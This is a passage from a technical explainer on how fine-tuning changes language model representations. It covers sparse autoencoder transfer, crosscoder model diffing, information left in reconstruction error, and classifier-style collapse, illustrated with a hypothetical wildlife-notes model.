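How well an SAE transfers depends on the model and the fine-tuning. Galichin and colleagues found almost no loss for Qwen2.5, which they attribute to conversations in its pretraining data. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) applies SAEs from the base version of Gemma 2 9B to its instruction-tuned version, citing earlier tests in which they transferred well. But an SAE for the original Gemma 2B couldn't reconstruct the representations of a version fine-tuned on Python code, whereas one for Mistral 7B still worked reasonably well after fine-tuning on mathematics. The wildlife group should therefore check the reconstruction error on its own model before interpreting any change in the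 latents.

### Model diffing

*Model diffing* means comparing a model's internal workings before and after further training. The wildlife group could run the same notes through both versions of its model, rank latents by how much their average activation changed, and read the passages that activate the top ones. The group doesn't have to decide beforehand what to look for. If a latent for invented place names became more active, the group could find a problem it had no test for.

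A *crosscoder* does this with one dictionary for both models. The same latent activations $z$ reconstruct both representations, but each model has its own directions:

$$\hat x_{\text{base}}=D_{\text{base}}\,z+b_{\text{base}},\qquad \hat x_{\text{tuned}}=D_{\text{tuned}}\,z+b_{\text{tuned}} .$$

A latent may represent something new if its direction is long in the tuned model but has almost no length in the base model. Galichin and colleagues cite work that used crosscoders to find latents of this kind for tool use and apologies.

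But the sparsity penalty can make an old feature look new. The usual version penalises a latent's contribution to each model separately. With the same penalty weight as in the earlier SAE examples, $p=0.3$, the penalty removes any contribution below $p/2=0.15$. A feature with strength 0.1 in the base model and 1 in the tuned model would therefore appear to exist only after fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning only made it ten times stronger. Similarly, a feature that fine-tuning only weakens can look erased.

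*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* uses crosscoders to explain why fine-tuning on reasoning problems can severely damage a model's general abilities. It finds that training repurposes shared features for reasoning and suppresses features specific to the base model. Suppression is closer to the erasure reading than feature drift is, though it may leave a weak signal that a probe could still detect.

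Chopra's comparison also found changes that nobody would have tested for. In the MultiNLI run, which has nothing to do with programming, four of the ten layer-22 latents that switched on or off most often were related to code, though ten is a small sample. Chopra also reports that safety training affects early layers unusually strongly, based on 30 switched latents at layer 7 compared with 10 at layer 22. But the method kept exactly ten latents for each unusually disruptive direction of change, so these totals only reflect the number of such directions. By the latent cosines in the table, safety training changed layer 7 slightly less than the mathematics and MultiNLI runs did.

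*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses diffing to predict side effects of fine-tuning and of attempts to remove knowledge from a model. *CANARY* (2026) uses an SAE trained on the base model to detect contaminated fine-tuning without labelled examples. It removes latents that respond to writing style and calculates a score from the remaining change. The score separated contaminated from clean models perfectly in most settings. With only five test prompts, a contaminated model still scored above a clean one about 98% of the time. Ignoring style reduces false alarms but could hide a change that shows up mainly in style.

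### Evidence left in the reconstruction error

Diffing with an SAE can find only changes that its dictionary represents. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) tests what the dictionary misses by trying to detect whether a document was in a model's fine-tuning data. It splits each representation into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, then trains a detector on each part.

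In experiments on Pythia models, detection was weaker from the SAE's reconstruction than from the full representation, and the error recovered much of the lost signal. Detection was also better from the error than from the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, which covered six architecture families. Text length, word frequencies and vector length didn't explain the result, and a test with shuffled labels indicated that chance didn't either.

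The full representation contained this signal, so the SAE had left out information that fine-tuning had not erased. If the wildlife group switched off every latent connected with one ranger's private notes, a detector might still identify those notes as training data. So even if model diffing found no trace of the notes, that wouldn't prove the group's model had retained nothing from them.

The result also counts against a simple version of the erasure reading. Before fine-tuning, the model's representations could not depend on which notes the group would later choose. Afterwards, they distinguish notes the model has trained on from similar ones it hasn't, although the labels did not mark this difference. Fine-tuning therefore adds some variation, even if it removes some too. The added distinction reflects the training history and not the content of the notes, so it is hardly a cleaner concept.

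*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* gives another reason not to treat the error as random noise. It finds that a linear function of the original representation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. Larger SAEs also have high error in mostly the same contexts as smaller ones, so making the SAE larger may not fix the problem.

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more useful dictionary either. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs on fine-tuned models used far fewer latents per example and had much lower errors than SAEs on base models, but the base-model SAEs were far better for detecting machine-generated text. Similarly, in the earlier example, shrinking the difference between day and night improved an SAE's scores while its latents for the time of day disappeared. The number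 of active latents also fell with depth in the fine-tuned models but not in the base ones, which could mean that representations tighten towards the output. The study leaves the cause for future work.

### Language models fine-tuned as classifiers

If the group trains a language model to read a ranger's note and output only "deer", "fox" or "badger", most of the obstacles to collapse disappear, because there are three classes, each note normally has one right answer, and the model has no later text to predict. Collapse still isn't guaranteed. During fine-tuning to assign labels, BERT's NC1 fell early and then levelled off.

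The distinction depends on the model's responses, not on whether it generates text. A chat model that learns to answer each note with just a species name is doing nearly the same task as a classifier, at least at the position where it writes the answer. Chopra's MultiNLI run may be an example, because the dataset has only three possible answers. That run changed the latents at layer 22 more than any other run did. But Chopra compared all token positions and didn't measure the variance within each answer, so the result can't show whether the representations collapsed.

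The available before-and-after comparisons suggest that instruction tuning changes representations less than classifier training can. In Prasanth K's study, the CKA between the original and adapted models was between 0.935 and 0.999, compared with 0.40 after Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet's labels. The task probably explains only part of this difference, because Prasanth K trained small adapters that left the test answers unchanged, while Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned the whole image encoder and examined its final output.

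Abrahao cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues that traces the geometry of language models from pretraining to post-training. One of its measures is *effective rank*, roughly the number of directions over which the variance is spread. During pretraining, the geometry changed in three phases rather than steadily in one direction. But effective rank doesn't show whether contexts with the same next token have moved closer together. For example, fine-tuning could raise the rank by adding several directions that separate categories, while shrinking the variation among those contexts.

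Abrahao's three shares would be more informative if someone computed them for one model before and after instruction tuning, using the same text and categories. The wildlife group could make a direct comparison by fine-tuning three copies of its model on the same notes. One copy would get a classification layer, another would write only the species name, and the third would write the full report. The group would then measure the variance within each species at the last token of the note, and train probes on that token to predict the time of day, which the first two copies don't need. If the type of response matters more than the type of training, the results for the copy that writes only the species name should be closer to the classifier's than to those of the copy that writes reports.
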